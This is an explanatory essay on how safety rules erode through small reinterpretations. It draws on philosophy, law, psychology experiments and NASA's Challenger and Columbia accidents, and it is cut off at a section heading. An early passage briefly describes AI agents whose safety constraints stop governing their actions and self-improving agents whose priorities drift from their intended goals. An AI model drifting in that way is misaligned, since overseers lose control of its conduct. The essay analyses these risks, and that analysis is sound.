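# How small reinterpretations erode safety rules, and how the total change can be detected

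## What it means for a rule to drift

Rule drift is a cumulative change in what a rule permits or forbids in practice, made in small steps without anyone deciding on the whole change. The rule's wording may stay the same. Engineers have seen drift in safety margins, judges in lines of precedent, and regulators in limits and tests. AI researchers now see it in the safety rules that AI companies write for themselves and in the rules that the companies train or instruct their systems to follow. Safety rules are especially prone to drift because most matter only rarely. The rest of the time, a looser reading does no visible harm and saves time or money for whoever asked for it.

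Suppose a school lets pupils leave the grounds at lunchtime only "in exceptional circumstances", so that children stay safe and staff know where they are. In September a teacher lets a pupil out to see the dentist. In October another pupil goes home for forgotten sports kit, which seems almost as exceptional, and in November another goes out for a birthday lunch. By spring forty pupils walk to the shops every day, and no teacher can name the day the school decided to allow it. This gradual change is rule drift. If the governors had instead debated the question and voted to let older pupils out, the same forty might be at the shops, but the rule would have changed by open amendment, with someone proposing the whole change and taking responsibility for it. A pupil who climbs the fence commits a plain violation, which doesn't change the rule because everyone still agrees that it forbids climbing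 the fence. If the staff let a new pupil go home every day at noon for necessary medical treatment, they adapt the rule. A daily event is hardly "exceptional" in ordinary speech, but this reading serves the rule's purpose by keeping the child safer.

Adaptation is a change in a rule's meaning that better serves the rule's original purpose in new circumstances or in light of new evidence. Erosion is rule drift that defeats that purpose. Both can happen in small steps, so the size of the steps does not distinguish them. Some drift neither helps nor harms the purpose.

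Recent work on AI safety uses terms that are easy to confuse with rule drift. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) defines constraint drift as the loss of "operational force" of safety-critical constraints while several AI agents work through a task together. The constraint is still in the prompt or the summary, but it no longer governs what the agents do. In rule drift, people still apply the rule, often in good faith, but their understanding of it has changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses intent drift to mean successive updates that shift an AI agent's priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. It lists evaluator drift as a separate risk, a useful distinction because change can't be measured reliably if the standard used to measure it has also changed.

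### Small steps and large totals

The teacher who allowed the birthday lunch compared it with the sports kit. This is last-step comparison, which means judging a new reading, design or decision by how little it differs from the one just before it. Fixed-reference comparison means judging it by how far it is from a stated starting point that does not change. Here, that starting point could be the dentist or, better, what the governors intended when they wrote the rule.

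For a rule whose strictness fits on a scale, such as a speed limit or a permitted dose, a little arithmetic shows how far apart the two comparisons can come. Call the starting value r₀ and the value after n steps rₙ. Last-step comparison accepts any step of size d or less. The most it can guarantee about the total is

|rₙ − r₀| ≤ n × d

and the right-hand side grows for as long as people keep taking steps. Every step can pass inspection while the sum has no ceiling at all. A ceiling needs a second condition, |rₙ − r₀| ≤ D, which someone checks against the original value at every step. With d = 1 and D = 5, a rule under steady pressure stops after five steps. Without D it has moved by 50 after fifty.

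How close a rule gets to the bound depends on the direction of the steps. If 100 steps of size 1 all go the same way, the rule ends up 100 from where it began. If each step is equally likely to tighten or loosen the rule, most of the movement cancels. The average squared distance after n such steps is n, because each step contributes 1 and the products of different steps average out to zero. The typical distance is therefore the square root of n, or about 10 for 100 steps. A modest bias moves the rule much further. If 60 of every 100 steps loosen the rule and 40 tighten it, the expected movement after 100 steps is 20, twice the typical distance without bias. After 10,000 steps it is 2,000, compared with 100 without bias.

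Real rules are seldom equally likely to move in either direction. The pupil who wants to go out asks, and the parent who would want her kept in doesn't know that anyone is asking. When requests for a new reading come mostly from people who gain by it, it is sensible to start by assuming one-way pressure. Distance alone doesn't prove pressure, though, because a rule that moves at random may also end up 10 steps from its origin after 100 small decisions. Statisticians can distinguish a steady push from noise with tools such as cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations until the total crosses a set threshold.

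Percentages work the same way, except that they compound. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10 units and its successors loosen it by 5% every year.

| Year | Limit | Change from last year | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11.03 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 11.58 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 12.16 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 16.29 | 5% | 63% |
| 14 | 19.80 | 5% | 98% |
| 15 | 20.79 | 5% | 108% |

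A limit that rises by 5% a year doubles in a little over 14 years. An alarm that sounds when the limit moves by 10% from the previous year's value never sounds, however long the rise continues. An alarm set at 20% from the original value sounds in year 4, even though its threshold is twice as high, because it measures the total change. Lowering the year-to-year threshold to 4% would catch this sequence, but not a rise of 3% a year, which doubles the limit in about 23 years.

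Fixed-reference comparison can also fail, because people can move the reference. Resetting the baseline turns it back into a last-step comparison with longer steps. If the regulator investigates the alarm in year 4, finds nothing wrong with a limit of 12.16 and makes that the new baseline, the alarm doesn't sound again until year 8. If the regulator resets the baseline then too, the next alarm is in year 12. By year 15 the limit has more than doubled, although the regulator has reviewed only three changes of about 22% each.

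There are still legitimate reasons to compare a change with the previous version of the rule rather than the original. The previous version is easy to find, the people who approved it still work nearby, and the original may rest on outdated knowledge.

### The heap and the park

Drift is easy to see when a rule uses numbers, but most rules contain words such as "safe", "exceptional" or "reasonable", where it is harder. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap, describes the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. A million grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998. Each step looks faultless, but repeating it often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain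 makes a heap.

The argument needs an ordered series of cases, each only slightly different from the next, and a word that is true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. The word must also appear to have what philosophers call tolerance, meaning that if it applies to one case, it applies to the next. In one version, the forced march, a speaker must judge each case in turn, and each answer seems to commit her to the next. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington finds the same reasoning in daily life, as when a dieter thinks one more chocolate never makes a difference, or someone thinks an unwelcome task can always wait until tomorrow.

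Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary, with a single grain making the difference, but that humans cannot know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that the meaning of "heap" is unsettled in the middle of the series. They say that any acceptable precise definition would draw a line somewhere, but no particular line is the right one. The dispute changes little for someone trying to protect a rule. On either view, nobody can identify the step at which to object, and someone who waits for a step that is clearly wrong compared with the one before will reach the end without objecting.

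The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* applies the puzzle to a safety rule. Suppose that driving on bald tyres counts as careless driving. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make it bald. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, so no one can break the rule. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying a minimum tread depth. The exact figure is arbitrary to within a molecule, but it gives everyone the same fixed reference. They cannot do this for careless driving in general, because people drive carelessly in more ways than any measurement could capture. Many safety rules have the same problem and need a fixed reference other than a number, such as a set of clear cases or a written statement of purpose.

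In the sorites paradox, the meaning of "heap" stays fixed while the cases change. When a rule drifts, the meaning changes too, because each case that someone accepts becomes part of what the word means to the next person who applies the rule.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules leave room for drift. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. The words do not dictate an answer in those cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he called this feature open texture, a term the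 philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced in 1945, and gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. The first is that rule-makers cannot know every combination of facts that will arise. The second is that their own aim is therefore partly unformed. Until someone brings an electric toy car to the park, nobody has settled how much quiet to give up for the children who would enjoy it.

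Hart's account of what the decision-maker does next comes close to describing how drift can start. The decision-maker asks whether the new case is sufficiently like the plain case in relevant respects, and if it is, she "chooses to add to a line of cases a new case". So far this is fixed-reference comparison, because the reference is still the plain case. The trouble begins when the next person compares a new case with the latest one in the line instead. One park keeper may admit a toy car because it is nothing like a real one, a colleague may then admit a mobility scooter because it is not much bigger than the toy, and another may admit a moped because it is not much faster than the scooter.

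Freezing the meaning of every word would prevent that, but Hart objected that it would settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The same objection applies to the ceiling D if it is an absolute bar, because it would then block adaptation along with erosion. D works better as a trigger for review. Once a rule has moved by D, people must openly decide whether to accept the whole distance, and they may well approve it.

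### How the meaning moves

The simplest way for a rule to drift is reinterpretation, in which the people who apply it come to read the same words differently. This can happen without bad faith, and the total change can be large. *Law and Language* allows that a series of judicial acts may change a law beyond recognition while the courts and all the lawyers still call it interpretation.

A precedent is an earlier decision that later decision-makers treat as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. Precedent makes last-step comparison seem respectable, because fairness requires treating like cases alike. Each extension of a precedent then becomes a reason for the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh counts this process among the slippery slopes in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy.

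A rule can drift through optimisation of a proxy even when its words and their accepted reading stay the same. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is about. Suppose an office must be able to empty in a fire, and the rule requires a drill time of under four minutes. The manager starts to announce drills the day before, then to hold them on Fridays, when half the staff work from home. The recorded time improves, but people would have no more time to escape a real fire, and the stairwell fills up with boxes. A proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, which concerned statistical regularities that collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes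 of control. They describe the wider problem as using a metric until further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful. A fixed reference doesn't prevent this drift if it refers to the proxy. The four-minute limit stays the same, so only a measurement of the target, such as an unannounced drill on a Tuesday, would reveal the change.

### A test for erosion

A rule may move for good reasons, so its distance from the start does not by itself show that anyone has done wrong. Neither does its distance from the literal wording. Schauer (2008) recounts a counterexample that the legal theorist Lon Fuller used against Hart, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep out a monument. In the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*,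 which *Law and Language* discusses at length, the appeal court instead read "vehicle" more broadly than usual. The law required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres, and a farmer had towed a chicken coop on iron wheels behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, partly because one of those purposes was to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage whatever they carry. The magistrates' decision also had some merit, since people ought to be able to tell from a criminal statute what it forbids.

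Judging whether a rule has eroded therefore depends mostly on its purpose. The test is whether the people who made the rule, or the people it protects, would have accepted the total change if it had been proposed all at once, and whether new evidence justifies it. If the answer to both is no, the change is erosion. If the makers would have refused but later evidence shows that they were mistaken about the danger, the change is adaptation, though it would have been better to decide on it openly. When the makers and the people protected disagree, the people protected have the stronger claim if the makers wrote the rule to bind themselves, because the makers then stand to gain from loosening it.

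The test requires a judgement about something that never happened, and Hart's point about unformed aims means that the rule's makers may have had no view on it. Minutes, stated reasons and objections raised at the time help, but some cases will stay open to dispute. The evidence has to bear on the purpose of the rule, so the fact that the last small step was acceptable does not count. Suppose the limit of 10 in the table applied to a contaminant in drinking water. If toxicologists have since found that the contaminant does no harm below 500, raising the limit to 20 is an adaptation. If nobody has measured anything since the first year, and the people who drink the water would have refused a doubling, the same increase is erosion, even though the limit never changed by more than 5% in a year.

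## Experiments on whether people notice gradual change

Arithmetic shows that small steps can add up to a large change without setting off an alarm, but not that people fail to notice the change. A reviewer with a good memory might refuse the fifth small step because he remembers where the first one started. Psychologists have tested whether reviewers will accept a change in stages that they would refuse all at once. The evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, and one of the two researchers who ran the most direct test no longer stands by it.

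### Auditing a jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had in mind an accountant whose best client submits slightly worse accounts each year. In the first of their four studies, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in the jar. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. A computer checked at random one time in ten, and participants lost $5 if it caught them approving an estimate that was off by more than 10%. Knowingly approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected loss of 50 cents, an average gain of 6 cents.

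The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in round 11. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, exceeded the permitted 10% error in round 4, and reached the same $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw identical estimates until round 16. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference in approvals over those last rounds should come from the earlier estimates.

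The later studies changed what the approvers earned to test whether greed explained the result. The percentages below are the shares of inflated estimates each group approved.

| Study | Participants | Approver's pay | After a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of each approved estimate | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | 4% of each approved estimate | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | 4% of each approved estimate | 56% | 32% |
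| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In every version, people approved more after a gradual rise, even when they earned money only by being right. Gino and Bazerman inferred that part of the effect happens outside awareness. In Study 3, participants who saw the gradual rise also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average against 7.4. They then completed word fragments such as "C H _ _ _", which could become "cheat" or "chimp", and produced fewer words related to dishonesty (0.96 against 1.34 on average). Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that they could not tell whether participants had missed the change or had seen it without thinking it unethical.

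Another possible explanation is that the gradual group was worse at judging the jar, rather than more tolerant of cheating. The group that saw the sudden jump had first seen ten photographs with roughly correct figures underneath, which is good practice at recognising $10 in pennies. The gradual group had seen one correct figure and then a series of increasingly wrong ones. Study 2 gives this explanation some support. When participants made their own estimates in the last four rounds and were paid for accuracy, the gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23.

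Comparing each estimate only with the previous one can't fully explain the results either. In Study 1, approvals in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, just when the estimates stopped rising. In the other group, they rose from 3% to 24%. People do seem to have compared each estimate with the one before it. But if that were their only comparison, both groups would have treated round 12 the same way, and their approval rates would have been similar.

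All of this depends on the data being sound. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. He says he never had access to the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. He has "lost faith in the paper's claims". The failed replication means that the table above is not reliable evidence that people are bad at spotting gradual change, though a single failure doesn't prove that they are good at it.

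### When the bad cases become rare

Other experiments keep the items the same and change how often each kind appears. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Some students saw half the dots come from the blue end throughout, while for the rest that share fell after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. As blue dots became rare, students in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, but those who saw a steady mix did not.

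The researchers then tried to prevent the effect. In one study, with 39 people, they told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the concept of blue still widened. In another, with 91 people, they asked some participants to answer consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The bonus reduced the shift a little, but the instruction alone did not. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was 22.0 for participants with no special instruction, 27.8 for those given only the instruction, and 15.3 for those also offered the bonus.

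The same thing happened with material closer to a safety rule. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to see milder faces as threats. Another 84 played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For some students that share fell to about 4%, and those students began to reject the kinds of ambiguous proposals they had earlier approved.

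An ethics board that succeeds in deterring bad research could drift towards strictness, refusing studies it would have approved in its first year, without anyone having proposed a stricter rule. It might also conclude that researchers behave no better than before, because it still finds plenty of studies to reject. If the board exists to protect volunteers while letting useful research go ahead, refusing harmless studies defeats half of that purpose, and the change is erosion. But the change is adaptation if volunteers now expect more protection and would have voted for the tougher standard. Levari and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a shopper, who should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, and a police officer, who shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

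The effect also occurs in reverse. When the researchers made blue dots more common, 22 participants became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, an inspector who sees serious faults every day may stop counting minor ones as faults. This could contribute to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, though judging dots is very different from making the engineering decisions she studied.

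The experimenters reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some of 37 participants and all at once for others, and the two groups' judgements shifted by about the same amount. This result counts against the idea that slowness itself deceives people. Their judgements shifted because of the mix of cases in front of them, however it had come about. The comparison differs slightly from the one in the penny-jar studies, where the size of the error jumped rather than the frequency of the items.

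Rarity doesn't always make people stricter. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot result with a large body of research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. When targets are rare, people miss a higher proportion of them because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A bag screener who almost never sees a weapon may therefore become more likely to miss one, while someone who sorts complaints into "serious" and "not serious" may start to count milder ones as serious, as the students did with the dots. Knowing that violations have become rare is not enough to predict which way a rule will drift.

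Levari and colleagues note that concepts such as bullying, trauma and addiction have also widened outside the laboratory in recent years, which psychologists call concept creep. "AI safety" looks like another example, as people now use the term for anything from biased hiring software to the loss of human control over advanced systems. There is little reason to think that rarity caused this widening, because the problems the term covers have not become rare.

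### Bribery in one step or two

"Slippery slope" can also mean that a person's own conduct gets worse by degrees. Nils Köbis and three colleagues at VU Amsterdam tested this idea in 2017 and found the reverse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students in the first of four studies played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts. Some could invite the public official who awarded the contracts on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in all later rounds. Others could first invite him to a banquet, for an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then on the holiday, for an advantage in all of them. Both routes cost the same in total. Participants were much more likely to bribe when they could do it in one step.

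The pattern held when the researchers paid real money and when real people played all the roles. Vice quotes the paper as putting the odds of severe bribery 4.82 times higher on the abrupt route. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in the share of people who paid the bribe is smaller than it suggests. If 20% of people committed severe bribery by the gradual route, about 55% would do so by the abrupt one.

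Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, and would rather take the whole benefit in a single act. The structure of the game probably contributes too, because someone on the gradual route has to say yes twice and so has two chances to stop. If 60% of people agreed to each invitation independently, only 36% would reach the holiday. A strong slippery slope would offset this drop, because the banquet would make the holiday easier to offer, but any such effect in these four studies was evidently too weak to do so.

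Other researchers find that gradual steps do matter. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people behave less ethically over a series of gradually increasing indiscretions. It attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) still lists gradual change among the things that make moral disengagement easier. How people come to behave badly themselves is therefore an open question.

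The bribery result matters less for rule drift than it first appears to. Köbis's participants knew that bribery was wrong and rated severe bribery as worse than mild bribery, whereas people who stretch a rule often believe they are applying it. They also seldom take every step themselves. In the school from the previous section, one teacher allowed the dentist and others may have allowed the sports kit and the birthday lunch, in which case nobody had to overcome a reluctance to do the same dubious thing twice.

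### How much this tells us about engineers, judges and regulators

It would be wrong to apply the percentages from these experiments to engineers, judges or regulators, because they all have better access to a fixed reference than any participant did. A student who judges pennies signs a statement that refers to a fixed standard, 10% of the true value, but she can't see the true value and has to rely on her eyes and the figures she has been shown. An engineer can look up the first measurement of a crack to see how much it has grown. A judge has to give reasons, usually after hearing a lawyer who is paid to point out how far the other side's reading departs from the statute. A regulator may have to publish a proposal and answer objections to it.

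Gradual change is harder to notice in an institution, however, than in the laboratory, where each participant saw the whole series in a single session. In a public agency, the official who approved the first exception to a rule may have retired before the tenth, and her successor can't notice a change whose beginning he never saw. So even if every laboratory participant noticed the change, a rule could still drift unnoticed in an office full of observant people if each of them saw only a few years of it.

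The order in which cases arrive can affect even experts' decisions. Levari and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, which draws its evidence from asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. These errors tend to alternate, because a yes makes a no more likely on the next case, so they should largely cancel out over time. The paper shows that the previous case can influence professionals, but not that their standards move steadily in one direction.

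The dot studies support the more modest claim that people who judge cases one at a time, with no fixed standard in view, can shift their threshold even when they have been warned about it and are trying not to. None of the seven studies tried the obvious remedy, which would be to show people their own earlier decisions at intervals.

None of these experiments used a language model as the reviewer, although people who grade AI outputs are known to change their criteria as they go. Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model 200 borderline cases in one long conversation, then give it each case again in its own new conversation. If the verdicts in the long conversation moved steadily away from the separate ones, by more than the model's answers normally vary, the sequence would be the likely cause. The comparison would be less clean with human reviewers, because they can't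 forget the previous cases.

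## How NASA came to accept damage its rules did not allow

Unlike the participants in those experiments, NASA's shuttle engineers had a written design, measurements of the parts they recovered after each flight, and a formal review before every launch. They still came to treat damage the design did not allow as routine, first on the boosters and later on the heat shield. Two accidents followed, each killing seven astronauts. In January 1986 hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke apart just over a minute after launch. In February 2003 Columbia broke up while returning to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing.

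### Rubber rings and hot gas

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them from steel segments stacked end to end, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran round every joint to keep the burning gas inside, and putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. The design therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

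Some engineers distrusted the joint before the shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, and the joint bent open instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. In January 1978 his branch chief sent a memo that Ray had drafted, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later, and the Commission found no reply to either.

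The first damage appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when gas burnt 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody raised it at the review before the third flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

NASA had listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", with the R standing for redundant, because the backup ring was supposed to hold if the first ring failed. New tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had bent. In December 1982 they changed the listing to "Criticality 1", which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The joint now breached a 1977 requirement that such systems survive any one failure, so in March 1983 NASA issued a waiver, a recorded permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. An associate administrator signed it less than a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials said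 NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but he denied this.

The new listing was more accurate, but neither the joint nor most people's view of it changed. Managers told the Commission they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases. Documents at Thiokol and Marshall used the old label for the joint long afterwards. The table shows how managers responded to some of the later damage.

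| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Burnt rings in two joints | Acceptable, because at most 0.090 inches could burn away and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in several joints and heat damage to a second ring, after the coldest launch so far (53°F) | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
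| April 1985 | A first ring at a nozzle joint that had burnt 0.171 inches and never sealed, and a second ring burnt 0.032 inches | A formal constraint on launches, then a waiver for each flight |
| October 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two joints between segments | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| Early January 1986 | Burnt rings in two joints | Challenger launched 16 days later, with its joints at about 31°F |

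The amount of damage that managers would accept grew from none to a predicted 0.090 inches, and then to a first ring that had failed to seal at all. The burns themselves did not get steadily deeper. The deepest burn that inspectors ever found between two segments was the first one, in 1981, and some later flights came back with no damage, so anyone who compared each flight with the last would often have seen an improvement.

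NASA's leak tests made the damage more frequent. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that could later let hot gas reach the rings. When technicians raised the pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it reached 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it in return for a better test.

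### A constraint that constrained nothing

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985. Under a 1980 Marshall policy, a problem this serious had to hold up launches until engineers resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy gave the Commission a much weaker definition, in which a constraint meant presenting data at each flight review to show that the latest observations were within NASA's experience and that the earlier analysis was still valid.

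Mulloy judged new burns against experience from earlier flights, so a burnt ring that was a reason not to launch the next flight under the policy could become a reason to go ahead. He could also waive the constraint he had imposed, and he did so for six flights in a row.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, later told the Commission he wanted to close it "because I was asked to do it." After the request, Marshall's tracking staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called that an error and said it was why the constraint did not come up at Challenger's review.

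On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Managers looked only at the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the flights without damage, it found that only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damage, but all four at 63°F or colder did.

### What a safety factor is for

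Managers defended the burnt rings by pointing to how much rubber was left. One ring had burnt to a depth of a third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Feynman objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, that this was not what engineers mean by the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage, which allows for heavy traffic or weak steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

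The bridge's safety factor measures how far the load can exceed expectations before any damage occurs, whereas the officials' factor measured how much worse the damage could get before the ring failed. Their factor is reassuring only if something limits the damage. The officials relied on a formula that engineers had fitted to scattered data, in which some measurements were twice the predicted value and others half. Feynman saw little wrong with such a formula itself, but thought it was a mistake to believe its answer. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had burnt almost twice as deep as the supposed maximum.

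The size of the margin also depended on who was describing it. The original design allowed none. The flight reviews of 1984 compared a predicted 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095, a margin of about 5%. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half, because a ring had survived a test with 0.125 inches missing and the worst burn between segments was 0.053 inches.

Feynman found the same decline in the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun with a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration. To certify an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two samples for twice as long without a failure. NASA first applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds,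 which reduced the required factor of two to a factor of one. Finally, officials argued that only a complete break, not a crack, should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

The last change could have been an adaptation. A cracked blade may run safely for some time, and the FAA was considering a rule that would take this into account if engineers had analysed the cracks with well-understood models and thoroughly tested materials. Feynman judged that NASA met none of these conditions. He accepted that NASA might be right about the cracks, but it had loosened the rule before it had the evidence.

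NASA eroded its safety rules by the same reasoning when it accepted burnt O-rings. Marshall's engineers had rejected the joint before it flew, and nobody had since learnt why the rings burnt on some flights but not others.

### Vaughan's cycle

The standard account of how NASA came to accept the damage is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found a cycle of five steps: engineers see a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. All five steps followed the February 1984 flight. Inspectors found burnt rings, Thiokol filed a problem report, its engineers calculated that no more than 0.090 inches could burn away, NASA's headquarters accepted the risk on 30 March, and the next shuttle took off a week later.

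The cycle is often good practice, but Vaughan found that each review took the previous one's result as its standard. For a review in February 1985, for example, managers justified the latest damage on a single chart. They called the risk acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, and cited the March 1984 review as their authority. By February 1985, NASA had not classified the joint as redundant for more than two years.

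Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. *System Effects*, her later chapter comparing the two accidents, explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, because a clean flight might follow a damaged one. Others were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, and some were so common that they seemed normal. The people at the top also depended on summaries from below. The chart of February 1985 replaced an 18-page briefing and left out the effect of cold, which the briefing had brought up. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's layers can hide how serious a problem is without anyone intending it.

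### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

Foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to stop ice forming on it. NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris during launch, apart from minor wear caused by heating. The shuttle's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from a height of one foot. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes engineers who said they would have had difficulty clearing that flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

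In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. NASA classed the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the matter after technicians repaired the heat shield, but the paperwork did not mention a fix for the foam. By 1990 NASA was treating such damage as a "turnaround" issue, or maintenance between flights. By 1993 managers were closing reports on the grounds that the debris was "in-family", or within what they had seen before.

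These labels had written definitions, but NASA did not apply them strictly. An "accepted risk" was supposed to come from circumstances that were understood and unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition, because engineers were still unsure of its cause and it was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. After a large piece came off in 1992, one NASA office called the loss an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue.

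The same ramp shed another large piece of foam in October 2002. Managers had classed every earlier known loss from the ramp as an anomaly, but they declined to do so this time. They asked for a study of the cause instead, and let the deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At the review before the first of those flights, the manager of the tank project argued that the chance of losing foam had not changed, so the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". This is a clear example of last-step comparison. An unchanged risk could still be high, and the Board later calculated that the ramp had shed foam on about 10% of flights.

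### Why the pressure ran one way

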